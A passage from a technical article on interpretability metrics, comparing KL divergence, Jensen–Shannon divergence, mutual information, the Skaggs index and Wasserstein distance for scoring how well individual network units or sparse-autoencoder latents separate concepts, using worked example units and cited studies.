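| KL from concept to contrast | 1 / (π²(1 − π)) |
| KL from contrast to concept | 1 / (π(1 − π)²) |
| JS divergence | 1 / (2π(1 − π)) |
| Total variation | all at π = 1/2, where it equals 2G(1/2) |

Reid and Williamson define total variation as twice the quantity used here, so their multiplier should be 4. The journal version prints 16, which does not follow from the formula.

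For a concept with a small base rate π, the gain cannot exceed π, because always answering "absent" is wrong only that often. As π shrinks, the JS weight grows like 1/(2π), so the product of weight and gain stays bounded. The KL weight grows like 1/π², so this product can grow like 1/π, in which case its sum over base rates approaching zero is infinite. Unit D has an infinite KL because its gain equals π at every base rate up to one half.

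Unit C identifies 1% of concept inputs with near certainty, so its gain is 0.01π. Its rare activations are such strong evidence that the gain stays at 0.01π until the base rate falls to about 1 in 10⁸⁵. Each tenfold drop in the base rate adds about 0.033 bits to the score, so 85 drops add 2.8 bits. Base rates below one in a million, which hardly any auditor would consider, contribute 93% of that total.

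Reversing the direction of the KL divergence moves the heaviest weight to base rates near 1, where the concept is almost always present. A useful unit must then identify the rare inputs that lack the concept. C cannot do this because an ordinary activation is almost no evidence of whether the concept is present.

KL's ranking of C above B is still correct when the concept is rare. *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) restates David Blackwell's 1951 result that a measurement with a larger f-divergence than another gives a lower error rate for some set of base rates. That set may not include the base rate a researcher cares about. Here, C gives the lower error rate when the concept appears in less than about 43% of inputs, and B does when it is more common. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, C avoids one error per 100,000 inputs and B avoids practically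 none, so the factor of 97 does not show how much better C is in use.

Reid and Williamson also attribute the difficulty of estimating KL from modest samples to its steep weight near zero. They describe a remedy, which they credit to an earlier author, that sets the weight to zero outside a chosen range of base rates. With a range from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000, A and B keep their scores of 3.02 and 0.029 bits. C's score falls from 2.80 to 0.10 bits, about three and a half times B's, and D's becomes finite, at 11.4 bits. An auditor still has to choose the limits, but can justify them by saying how rare the concept might be.

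For a concept with several classes, the usual approach is to compare classes in pairs or each class with the rest. *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge* (Williamson and Cranko, 2024) extends the link between divergence and the best achievable error to more than two distributions at once.

### Assuming that activations are normal

If both conditional distributions are normal, KL depends only on their means μ and standard deviations σ:

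$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P} + \frac{\sigma_P^2 - \sigma_Q^2}{2\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}\right]$$

The first two terms compare the spreads and the third compares the means. For B, only the third term is non-zero, giving 0.2²/(2 ln 2) = 0.029 bits. The formula is convenient because it needs no histogram and is finite whenever both groups have non-zero variance.

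It can be badly wrong for other shapes. Applied to the means and standard deviations of unit A, an on/off unit, it gives 39.8 bits instead of 3.02. For unit C, it gives 1.73 bits instead of 2.80 in one direction, which is the right order of magnitude, but 0.585 bits instead of 0.0145 in the other. The fitted curve spreads C's rare activations into a wide bell, so ordinary contrast inputs look like much stronger evidence against the concept than they are.

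It therefore matters whether real activations are close enough to normal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes activations for a single concept as "Gaussian-like", meaning close to normal. Its main statistics come from the language model Llama-3.2-3B on five text-classification datasets. Average skewness, which measures asymmetry, is within 0.01 of zero on all five. Average kurtosis ranges from 3.16 to 3.99, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

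Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that a higher value means more of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. That paper subtracts 3, so its normal value is 0, and readers need to check which convention a paper uses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes its average kurtosis values as nearly identical to the normal value, but an average over neurons can hide a few extreme ones. On concept inputs, unit C has a kurtosis of about 64. If 1.5% of a layer's units were like C and the rest were exactly normal, the average would be 3.9.

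The study also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a generous tolerance. It rescaled each neuron's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then compared the share of activations below each value with the share expected from a normal distribution. A neuron passed if the two shares never differed by more than 10 percentage points. C would fail this test, but between 91.3% and 99.95% of neurons passed, depending on the dataset. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia articles where kurtosis was 3.99, 8.7% of neurons failed, and some of them could be units like C. On IMDB film reviews, almost none failed although kurtosis was 3.93, so the excess kurtosis there probably comes mostly from milder tails in neurons that passed.

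Milder tails can still distort KL. Suppose a unit is the same as C, except that its activations on 1% of concept inputs are centred five standard deviations above the rest. This unit passes the test, with a largest difference of about 3 points. The normal formula gives it 0.02 bits, but its true KL is 0.10 bits. The test misses this because it detects a large share of activations in the wrong place, while KL can depend on a small share that is very far out.

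The choice of texts may also have made the distributions tidier. For Llama, the study kept only texts the model had classified correctly, and it recorded activations just before the model named the class. The statistics therefore describe correct classifications, but an auditor also needs to know how a unit behaves on inputs the model gets wrong.

Other measurements suggest that normality depends on the model and on where in the network activations are recorded. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that activations entering a language model's MLP blocks, which contain its neurons in the narrow sense, are roughly normal with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It cites earlier work that found activations inside the blocks are closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *DartQuant* (2025) also models activations in Llama-2 and Llama-3 as Laplace. These studies pooled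 all inputs, and mixing normal distributions with different spreads can produce heavy tails, so they do not contradict *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. The largest activations also vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

The shape of the contrast distribution affects KL most in the far tail, where there are no data to check it. Replacing C's normal curves with Laplace curves of the same standard deviations would reduce its KL from 2.80 to 0.31 bits, because the two shapes imply such different probabilities of a contrast input reaching 20. Under the normal curve, this would happen less than once in 10⁸⁸ inputs, a rate no dataset could confirm.

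A large spread term also needs checking before it is interpreted. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) fitted multidimensional normal distributions to language-model activations on 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful tweets. The terms for spread and correlation made up 93 to 94% of the divergence. The researchers also compared the two groups' spreads and correlations directly, then repeated the comparison with shuffled labels to see how much difference chance alone would produce. The observed difference was marginal in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and within the range of chance in BERT (p = 0.130), so much of that 93 to 94% could be sampling noise.

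### Empty bins and smoothing constants

Unlike a normal fit, a histogram makes no assumption about shape, but it often has empty bins. Ponde and colleagues also computed KL for each neuron, sorting its activations into 50 bins and averaging the results over all neurons. Out of six categories of text, hateful and non-hateful tweets had the lowest KL of any pair in both models. But 100 sentences spread over 50 bins will usually leave some bins with values from only one group, and the printed formula has no term to keep KL finite in that case. The size of these averages therefore depends on a rule for handling such bins that the formula leaves out. Distances measured by angle also support the finding that the tweets are hard to separate, since the average distance between the two groups was only 1.2% greater than the average distance within them.

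The usual fix is to give empty bins a small probability ε. If 1 concept sentence out of 100 falls in a bin that is empty for the contrast set, and ε is 10⁻⁸, that sentence adds 0.01 × log₂(0.01/10⁻⁸) = 0.20 bits, which is seven times unit B's entire score. The next table shows the effect on the test units, assuming that C's rare activations all fall in one histogram bin that contains no contrast inputs.

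| Unit | Exact KL | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| C | 2.80 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| D | infinite | 12.3 | 25.6 | 38.9 |

A's score is unaffected because both of its values occur in the contrast set. D's score depends almost entirely on ε. C's score varies sixfold and is always far below the exact value, because a histogram cannot measure how improbable an activation of 20 would be without the concept.

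*Less is Enough* (2026) works out this dependence for a related use of KL, which compares the sets of sparse-autoencoder latents that two datasets activate. It mixes a small uniform probability, set by ε, into the second distribution. Each latent missing from the second dataset then adds an amount to the score that grows with log(1/ε). For a small enough ε, the score is approximately the number of missing latents multiplied by a constant that depends on the researcher's choice of ε. Scores can therefore be compared between datasets that use the same ε, but not between studies that use different values.

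"KL divergence of activations" can also mean a comparison of activation patterns across a whole layer, which cannot identify which single unit separates two concepts. Working with image networks, Ponde and colleagues divided each image's activations by their total to get each neuron's share, then compared these shares with the average pattern for a class, using ε = 10⁻⁸. With Indian roads as the reference class, photographs of Turkish roads scored higher than other photographs of Indian roads. With sleeping cats as the reference, standing cats scored about the same as other sleeping cats.

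Even when KL is computed exactly, many inputs or very few can produce similar scores. A scores 3.02 bits and C scores 2.80, but A's score comes from 60% of concept inputs and C's from 1%. A simple check is to remove the 1% of concept inputs with the highest activations and recompute the score. A's barely changes, at 2.99 bits, while C's drops to almost zero. The score would be the same whether the removed inputs were one rare and important kind of harmful request or a handful of corrupted files, so an auditor should then read them.

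## Jensen–Shannon distance and mutual information

KL is sensitive to rare activations because it divides by the contrast density alone, which can be close to zero. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence divides by the mixture M = (P + Q)/2 instead. M is the distribution of the unit's activation when half of the inputs contain the concept. JS is the average KL divergence of the two conditional distributions from this mixture:

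$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

M is never less than half of P or half of Q, so the ratios P/M and Q/M never exceed 2. A single input therefore contributes at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, whereas each of unit C's rare activations contributed about 282 bits to its KL. JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. It stays the same when P and Q are swapped, and it needs no smoothing constant.

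An equivalent formula uses entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which measures in bits how uncertain a value drawn from P is:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(P) + H(Q)\big]$$

In the mixture, unit A is on for 30.5% of inputs, which gives an entropy of 0.887 bits. P and Q have entropies of 0.971 and 0.081 bits. Their average is 0.526 bits, which is 0.361 bits less than the mixture's entropy.

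| Unit | KL from concept to contrast (bits) | JS divergence (bits) | JS distance (its square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.02 | 0.361 | 0.601 |
| B | 0.029 | 0.0072 | 0.085 |
| C | 2.80 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| D | infinite | 1 | 1 |

JS is also more stable than KL when a few contrast inputs change. When one contrast image in 60 shows another dog, the dog unit's KL as a golden retriever detector drops from infinity to 3.02 bits, but its JS falls only from 0.396 to 0.361 bits.

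### Rare tails, wide gaps and direction

This stability also makes JS nearly insensitive to unit C's rare activations. A tail that covers 1% of concept inputs and no contrast inputs adds about 0.005 bits, however far out it lies. C would therefore get the same score with its rare activations around 10, 20 or 40, whereas its KL depends heavily on that distance. In the weighting over base rates, rates below 1 in 1,000 contribute only about 0.1% of C's JS divergence. JS therefore ranks C last of the four units, below the barely separated B. An auditor who used this ranking to look for the one rare kind of harmful request that C detects would discard the best unit in the layer.

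A unit with a low score can still rank high if most other units score even lower. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) relied on this to find differences between two sets of images. In its benchmark, both sets might show dogs, but about 5% of the images in one set also contain surfboards and about 5% in the other contain motorcycles. The method computes the JS divergence between the two sets for every latent of a sparse autoencoder, then ranks the latents by it. A latent that fired on every surfboard and on nothing else would score only 0.025 bits.

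The descriptions produced from this ranking had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct answers, based on their text encodings. An older method, which captions the images and has a language model compare the captions, reached 0.30. The new method's performance was almost unrelated to how rare the difference was. The test covered the whole procedure, including how the latents get their labels, so it doesn't show whether another divergence would have ranked the latents better. It does suggest that a JS ranking can find a difference present in 5% of images. For a difference present in 0.1% of images, a perfect latent would score about 0.0005 bits, which is hard to distinguish from chance differences.

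JS doesn't indicate whether a unit is more active with the concept or without it. Flora and colleagues add the sign of the difference in means, which assigns each latent to one of the two sets. This works for latents that are simply more active in one set, but it fails for unit D, which has the highest possible JS divergence and a difference in means of zero.

JS also does not measure the size of the gap between two groups once they stop overlapping. D would score 1 bit whether its values were −1,000 and +1,000 or −0.001 and +0.001. A later layer that adds noise or rounds its inputs could erase the narrow gap but would preserve the wide one.

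### The square root

Many papers report the JS distance, the square root of the JS divergence, because it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The divergence can break this rule. Suppose a unit is never on for cats, on for half of all dogs and always on for horses. The JS divergence from cats to horses is 1 bit, but cats to dogs and dogs to horses are 0.311 bits each, so the detour adds up to only 0.62 bits. With square roots, the direct route is still 1, but the two steps are 0.558 each and add up to 1.12, so the inequality holds.

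*A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe, 2008) proved that distributions can be represented as points in a space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one, where the straight-line distance between any two points is their JS distance. This makes the distance suitable for methods such as clustering, which can group concepts that a unit responds to similarly.

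Taking the square root doesn't change how units rank, but it matters a great deal when averaging them, because it raises low scores by a much larger factor than high ones. A's divergence is 50 times B's, but its distance is only about seven times B's. One layer might have 100 units that each have a divergence of 0.01 bits, while another has one unit that separates the concept perfectly and 99 that carry no information. Both layers have an average divergence of 0.01 bits, but the average distance is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

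The JS function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the distance rather than the divergence, and it uses natural logarithms unless the user sets another base. A paper could therefore report Unit A's score as 0.361 (divergence in bits), 0.601 (distance in bits), 0.251 (divergence with natural logarithms) or 0.501 (distance with natural logarithms). With SciPy's default setting, a perfect unit scores 0.83 rather than 1.

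### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. For a concept label c and an activation x, it compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

$$I = \sum_c \sum_x P(c,x)\,\log_2\frac{P(c,x)}{P(c)\,P(x)}$$

Let π_c be the base rate of class c and P_c(x) the distribution of the activation in that class. The probability of the pair is then P(c, x) = π_c P_c(x), and the overall distribution of the activation is the weighted mixture M_π(x) = Σ π_c P_c(x). Substituting both into the formula cancels π_c inside the logarithm:

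$$I = \sum_c \pi_c \sum_x P_c(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_c(x)}{M_\pi(x)} = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,M_\pi)$$

When a test set has two equally common classes (π_c = 1/2), the JS divergence is exactly the mutual information between the activation and the label. Briët and colleagues describe the weighted version as the transmission rate of a communication channel in which someone sends a label and the receiver sees only the activation.

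By this identity, JS is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing whether the unit is on. In a balanced test set, the label of a new input starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If unit A is on, the concept is present with a probability of 98%, which leaves 0.12 bits. If A is off, the probability is 29%, which leaves 0.87 bits. A is on for 30.5% of these inputs, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.64 bits, a reduction of 0.36 bits.

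Computing mutual information requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the rule used to read the activation. A reversible transformation of the activation leaves mutual information unchanged, and discarding detail can lower it but never raise it. For example, recording only whether D is above zero lowers its JS divergence from 1 to 0.311 bits, because negative values can no longer be distinguished from zero. The score is therefore an upper limit on the information a simple threshold could extract.

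### When the concept is rare

JS weights P and Q equally, which doesn't match how often most concepts appear in a model's inputs. Mutual information can use the real base rate instead. For unit A, mutual information falls by a factor of 120 as the concept becomes rare, although P and Q stay the same.

| Base rate | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy of the label (bits) | Share of the label's entropy |
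|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.361 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.192 | 0.469 | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0114 | 26% |

Most of the fall occurs because a rare concept leaves little uncertainty about the label for a unit to remove. If only 1 input in 1,000 has the concept, "absent" is nearly always the right answer. The third column of the table gives the uncertainty about the label, which is the most information any unit could provide. Dividing the mutual information by this value gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the activation completely determines the label.

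Normalising makes rare and common concepts easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. A's share rises to 41% and then falls, reaching about 14% at a base rate of one in a million. Only a perfect unit such as D keeps the same share, 100%, at every base rate. Papers that report normalised mutual information therefore need to give the base rate. They also need to give the label's entropy, because 26% of 0.0114 bits is little information in absolute terms.

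For rare concepts, mutual information leads back to KL. An identity that Briët and colleagues use in their paper implies, for two classes, that

$$I = \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \mathrm{KL}(M_\pi\,\|\,Q)$$

As π shrinks, M_π approaches Q and the last term vanishes faster than the first, so mutual information is roughly the base rate multiplied by the KL divergence from concept to contrast. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this approximation gives 0.00302 bits for A, very close to the exact value. For C it gives 0.0028 bits, 28 times too high. The approximation becomes accurate for C only at the extremely low base rates that produce most of its KL.

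Using the real base rate can also reverse a ranking. B carries more information than C in a balanced test set, but C carries more when the concept appears in fewer than about 21% of inputs. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, C provides 0.00010 bits and B provides 0.00003. A researcher who screens units for a rare concept with the equally weighted JS would wrongly rank B above C.

### More than two concepts

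Both scores extend to k classes. With equal weights, the JS divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{JS}(P_1,\dots,P_k) = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(P_i), \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i$$

The mutual information between a unit's activation and a label with k equally common classes is at most log₂ k bits, the entropy of the label. A unit reaches this limit only if the classes' activation ranges don't overlap.

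Because of this limit, a unit that perfectly represents a single concept can score far below the maximum. A perfect noun detector is on for every noun and off for every verb, adjective and adverb. In the mixture of four classes it is on a quarter of the time, so its JS divergence is 0.81 bits out of a possible 2. Its score is lower because it doesn't distinguish verbs, adjectives and adverbs from one another. The same kind of detector does worse as the number of classes grows, and with 14 classes it scores 0.37 bits out of a possible 3.81.

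A high multi-class score does not imply that a unit responds to only one concept, because the highest score goes to a unit that responds to every class with a different strength for each. Whether such a unit counts as "monosemantic" depends on the definition. The score also does not identify which class a unit detects. A perfect noun detector, a perfect verb detector and a unit that is on for everything except nouns all get the same score. To find out which concept a unit encodes, a researcher has to compare each class with the rest or look at the separate distributions.

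### A separability score for whole layers

Fereidouni and colleagues built the best-developed score of this kind for language models. Autoencoders reduce the sharing of units between concepts but don't end it: about 18% of the most active latents in one autoencoder were common to all four parts of speech, compared with 38% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons. To measure how well even shared units keep concepts apart, the researchers took the JS divergence between all k conditional distributions, divided it by its upper limit and took the square root:

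$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(P_{j,1},\dots,P_{j,k})}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} D_j$$

Here P_{j,i} is the distribution of unit j's activation for concept i, and S is the average over all d units in the layer. In a balanced test set, D_j is the square root of the normalised mutual information, because log₂ k is the entropy of a label with k equally common values. The researchers call D_j a distance, although with more than two concepts it does not measure the distance between two things.

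The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with four existing autoencoders that differ in size and in how many latents are active at once, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one autoencoder. The five datasets cover parts of speech (four classes), AG News topics (four), emotions (six), named entity types (seven) and subjects of encyclopaedia entries from DBpedia (14). The training sets contain between 16,000 and 120,000 examples.

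The last row of the table is not from their paper. It applies the formula to a perfect on/off detector of one class.

| Layer | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | Named entities | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.308 | 0.405 |
| Gemma, 16k latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.511 | 0.543 |
| Gemma, 16k latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
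| Gemma, 65k latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.537 | 0.644 |
| Gemma, 65k latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek, neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.325 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek, latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.718 |
| Perfect detector of one class | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Every autoencoder scored higher than the neurons of its own model on every dataset. Larger autoencoders scored higher than smaller ones with a similar number of active latents, and among those of equal size, the sparser one always scored higher. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that autoencoders separate concepts better than neurons do and that sparsity is critical to this. They could also suppress concepts more selectively in layers with higher scores.

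Because the score is a square root, two scores differ by a smaller ratio than the amounts of information they represent. If every unit in a layer had the average score, each DBpedia neuron would provide 16% of the label's entropy (0.405²) and each latent in the best Gemma autoencoder would provide 46% (0.680²). A 68% higher score would correspond to almost three times as much information per unit.

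### Units that get a score of 1 automatically

Under the score's one special rule, a unit whose activations all come from a single concept gets a score of 1 without any calculation. The consequences described here are inferred from the formula and this rule, not reported in the paper.

The rule fits the idea of a monosemantic unit and corrects the formula's low scores for single-concept detectors. On DBpedia, it raises the score of a perfect detector of one class from 0.31 to 1. But it also gives a score of 1 to a latent that fires on a single example out of 100,000 and misses all the others in that class. If zeros counted as activations, the formula would score such a latent close to 0. A rarely active latent can also score 1 by chance. A latent that fires on only one example always does, and if a latent unrelated to four equally common classes fires on only two examples, both will belong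 to the same class a quarter of the time.

The rule can hardly ever help the neurons that the autoencoders are compared with. Fereidouni and colleagues note that all neurons in the base model are active on all inputs, so no neuron's activations come from one concept alone. Any automatic scores of 1 therefore go to the autoencoders and widen the gap. For example, if 46% of the latents in the best Gemma autoencoder got an automatic 1 on DBpedia and the rest did no better than the average neuron, the layer would still score about 0.68.

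The effect may not be that large. In this autoencoder, 93 of about 65,000 latents are active at a time, so the average latent would fire on roughly 140 of 100,000 examples, far too many to all fall into one class by chance. But the result depends on how unevenly the latents fire, and many may hardly fire at all on a narrow dataset. The autoencoders also score better on the measure of shared units, which doesn't use the special rule.

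The average share of inputs on which a latent fires (active latents divided by total latents) ranges from 0.14% to 1.7% across the four Gemma autoencoders. On all five datasets, the autoencoder whose latents fire least often scored highest and the one whose latents fire most often scored lowest. This could be because sparse latents separate concepts better, or because rare latents receive more automatic scores of 1. Small samples also tend to push JS estimates upwards, which would favour rare latents. Publishing the share of latents with an automatic 1, and the average score without them, would help to distinguish these explanations.

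For their concept-suppression experiments, the researchers excluded latents that fire on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs, because these latents provide too little activity to work with. They don't describe a similar cut-off for the separability score. In the extreme case where no images activate a latent, Filus and Pokuciński give it a coherence score of 0 instead of excluding it.

The result also depends on whether a latent's zeros count as activations. The special rule makes most sense if they don't, because a latent that is zero outside one concept then has only one distribution and nothing to compare it with. But leaving out zeros discards the difference in how often a latent fires. Unit A, for example, always has the value 1 when it is on, whether or not the concept is present, so leaving out zeros reduces its JS distance from 0.60 to 0. The published formula doesn't specify whether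 to include zeros, so anyone who reuses the score has to decide and report the choice.

Averaging over all units also gives a latent that detects legal citations as much weight in the score for emotions as one that detects anger. A layer with a few excellent detectors among thousands of irrelevant latents could therefore score lower than a layer in which every unit is mediocre. Disentanglement researchers address a related problem with the mutual information gap, which compares the two units most informative about each factor.

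### Mutual information in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used mutual information for decades to measure how well a cell's response identifies a stimulus. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded 771 units in the visual areas of 26 rats. Their information analysis used ten objects, each in 23 versions that differed in properties such as position and size. They treated the 230 images as separate classes and counted each unit's spikes in a 150-millisecond window. The mutual information between image and spike count measures how distinguishable the 230 response distributions are. If all images were equally common, a unit that distinguished them perfectly would provide 7.8 bits.

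The researchers give two reasons for choosing this measure. It sets an upper limit on how well anyone could reconstruct the stimulus from a single response, without committing to a particular method of decoding. It can also separate the contributions of properties that vary together. Bright objects drive many visual cells, so a cell that seems to recognise an object may only be responding to its brightness. Because each image has a fixed brightness, the total splits exactly into information about brightness and the information that remains once brightness is known:

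$$I(\text{response};\,\text{image}) = I(\text{response};\,\text{brightness}) + I(\text{response};\,\text{image}\mid\text{brightness})$$

Tafazoli and colleagues found that the second part makes up a much larger share of the total in the last visual area they studied than in the first. An auditor could use the same split for a language model, for instance to check whether a unit that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is only responding to text length.

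Typical mutual information values for single neurons can be very low. Ebitz, Tu and Hayden (2020), in *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits*, recorded 422 neurons in three brain regions while macaques chose between coloured shapes. On average, a neuron provided 0.03 to 0.07 bits per trial about the chosen option. Identifying one of the nine combinations of colour and shape would take up to 3.17 bits, so the average neuron provided at most about 2% of that.

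The study also shows that a neuron's activity is a poor substitute for the information it provides. When the monkeys were following a simple rule, such as always choosing the blue shape, neurons in all three regions fired less than during other choices but provided more information about the choice, both per trial and per spike. In the ventral striatum, for example, information rose from 0.03 to 0.06 bits per trial and from 0.004 to 0.012 bits per spike.

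### The Skaggs index

Estimating mutual information requires the full distribution of responses to every stimulus, which takes a lot of data. Researchers who study place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, often use a simpler measure named after the neuroscientist William Skaggs. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, give it as

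$$\mathrm{SI} = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

Here p_i is the share of time that the animal spends in location i, r_i is the cell's average firing rate there, and r̄ is its overall average rate. The result is in bits per spike. A cell that fires in only one of 100 equally visited locations scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per spike. Multiplying by r̄ gives bits per second. If two cells have the same firing pattern across locations but one fires ten times as often, they score the same per spike, but the more active cell scores ten times as high per second.

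The formula is an approximation to mutual information that assumes Poisson firing, in which spikes occur independently at a rate that depends only on the location. Divide time into steps of length Δ, so short that a cell fires at most once in each. The chance of a spike in location i is then r_iΔ, and the mutual information per step is

$$\sum_i p_i\left[r_i\Delta\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r} + (1-r_i\Delta)\,\log_2\frac{1-r_i\Delta}{1-\bar r\Delta}\right]$$

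The second term is the information from the absence of a spike. For small Δ it is approximately Σ p_i(r̄ − r_i)Δ/ln 2, which is zero because r̄ is the average of the r_i. Dividing the remaining term by Δ gives bits per second, and dividing again by r̄ gives the Skaggs index. The index therefore depends only on average rates, and computing it doesn't require choosing how to bin the responses.

Sorting firing rates into groups can limit mutual information. *Dynamic control of hippocampal spatial coding resolution by local visual cues* computes mutual information over 100 locations using four groups of firing rates, so the result can't exceed 2 bits, however precisely a cell's firing indicates location. But Sheintuch and colleagues found that the Skaggs index is too high when data are limited, especially for cells that rarely fire. In one of their examples, a cell with no significant preference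 for any location scored higher than a more active cell with a clear preference.

Researchers use the index on artificial networks as well as brains. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* applies it to the activations of units in a model of the hippocampus, over the locations that an agent visits. Artificial units usually have one activation per input and no spikes, so the formula's assumption doesn't hold, and the result is better interpreted as a measure of how unevenly the average activation is spread across locations.

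With two equally common classes in place of locations, test unit A has average activations of 0.6 and 0.01. It scores 0.88 bits per activation, or 0.27 bits per input, while its mutual information is 0.36 bits per input. The 0.09-bit difference comes from inputs on which A is off, which the index leaves out because silence in a very short time step is uninformative.

The formula fails for B and C. Both average 0.2 with the concept and 0 without it, so both get 1 bit per activation, the highest possible score for two equally common classes, even though B's distributions almost coincide. Adding 10 to all of B's activations would cut the score to 0.00007 bits without changing how distinguishable the distributions are. For D, both averages are zero, so the index is undefined. The index is therefore suitable only for units that are never negative and for which zero means "off", such as the latents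 of a sparse autoencoder.

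## Wasserstein distance and the scale of activations

The JS divergence gives unit D the same score whether its concept and contrast activations lie a thousand apart or a thousandth apart. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart they are. It is the smallest average distance the contrast activations would have to move along the number line to have the same distribution as the concept activations.

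For a single unit, a formula gives the answer directly. Let F_P(x) be the share of concept inputs with an activation of x or less, and F_Q(x) the same share for the contrast set. Both curves climb from 0 to 1 as x increases, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between them:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \int |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\,dx$$

Between activations of 0 and 1, unit A's curves are at 0.40 and 0.99, so the area between them is 0.59. B's curves have the same shape but are 0.2 apart horizontally, which gives a distance of 0.2. C's curves differ by only 0.01, but over an interval about 20 wide, so its distance is also 0.2. D's curves differ by 0.5 from −1 to +1, which gives a distance of 1.

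For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between values in matching positions after both samples are sorted (Jang, Won and colleagues, 2025, *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*). Suppose the concept activations are 3, 0, 8 and 1, and the contrast activations are 0, 2, 0 and 1. Sorted, they are 0, 1, 3, 8 and 0, 0, 1, 2. The differences are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the distance is 2.25. No other pairing gives a smaller total. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) proves this by showing that if two pairs cross, swapping their partners never increases the total. The area formula still works for samples of different sizes.

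### Small shifts and rare tails

Shifting every activation by 0.2 gives the same Wasserstein distance as shifting one in a hundred by 20, so B's small shift and C's rare tail can't be told apart by the distance alone. Removing the 1% of concept inputs with the highest activations reveals the difference, because B's distance falls only to about 0.18, while C's falls almost to zero.

For A, B and C, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference in means. The two are always equal when the concept pushes activations in only one direction, so that concept inputs are at least as likely as contrast inputs to exceed any threshold. They differ only when some activations go up and others go down, as D's do. Many sparse-autoencoder latents fire more often and more strongly with their concept, so a researcher could get the same number for them by subtracting two averages.

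Wasserstein distance is more sensitive than JS to how far out a tail lies, but less sensitive than KL. When C's rare activations are around 10, 20 or 40, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, whereas KL grows roughly with the square of the tail's position and JS does not change.

The Wasserstein-2 distance gives long moves more weight by squaring each move before averaging, then taking the square root. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula that covers both versions. It uses the quantile F⁻¹(t), the activation below which a share t of the inputs falls:

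$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\int_0^1 \big|F_P^{-1}(t) - F_Q^{-1}(t)\big|^p\,dt\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of a unit's activations is the area between their cumulative distribution functions. With p = 2, distances are squared, so moving one activation by 20 counts as much as moving 10,000 activations by 0.2 each.

| Unit | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|
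| A | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.74 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

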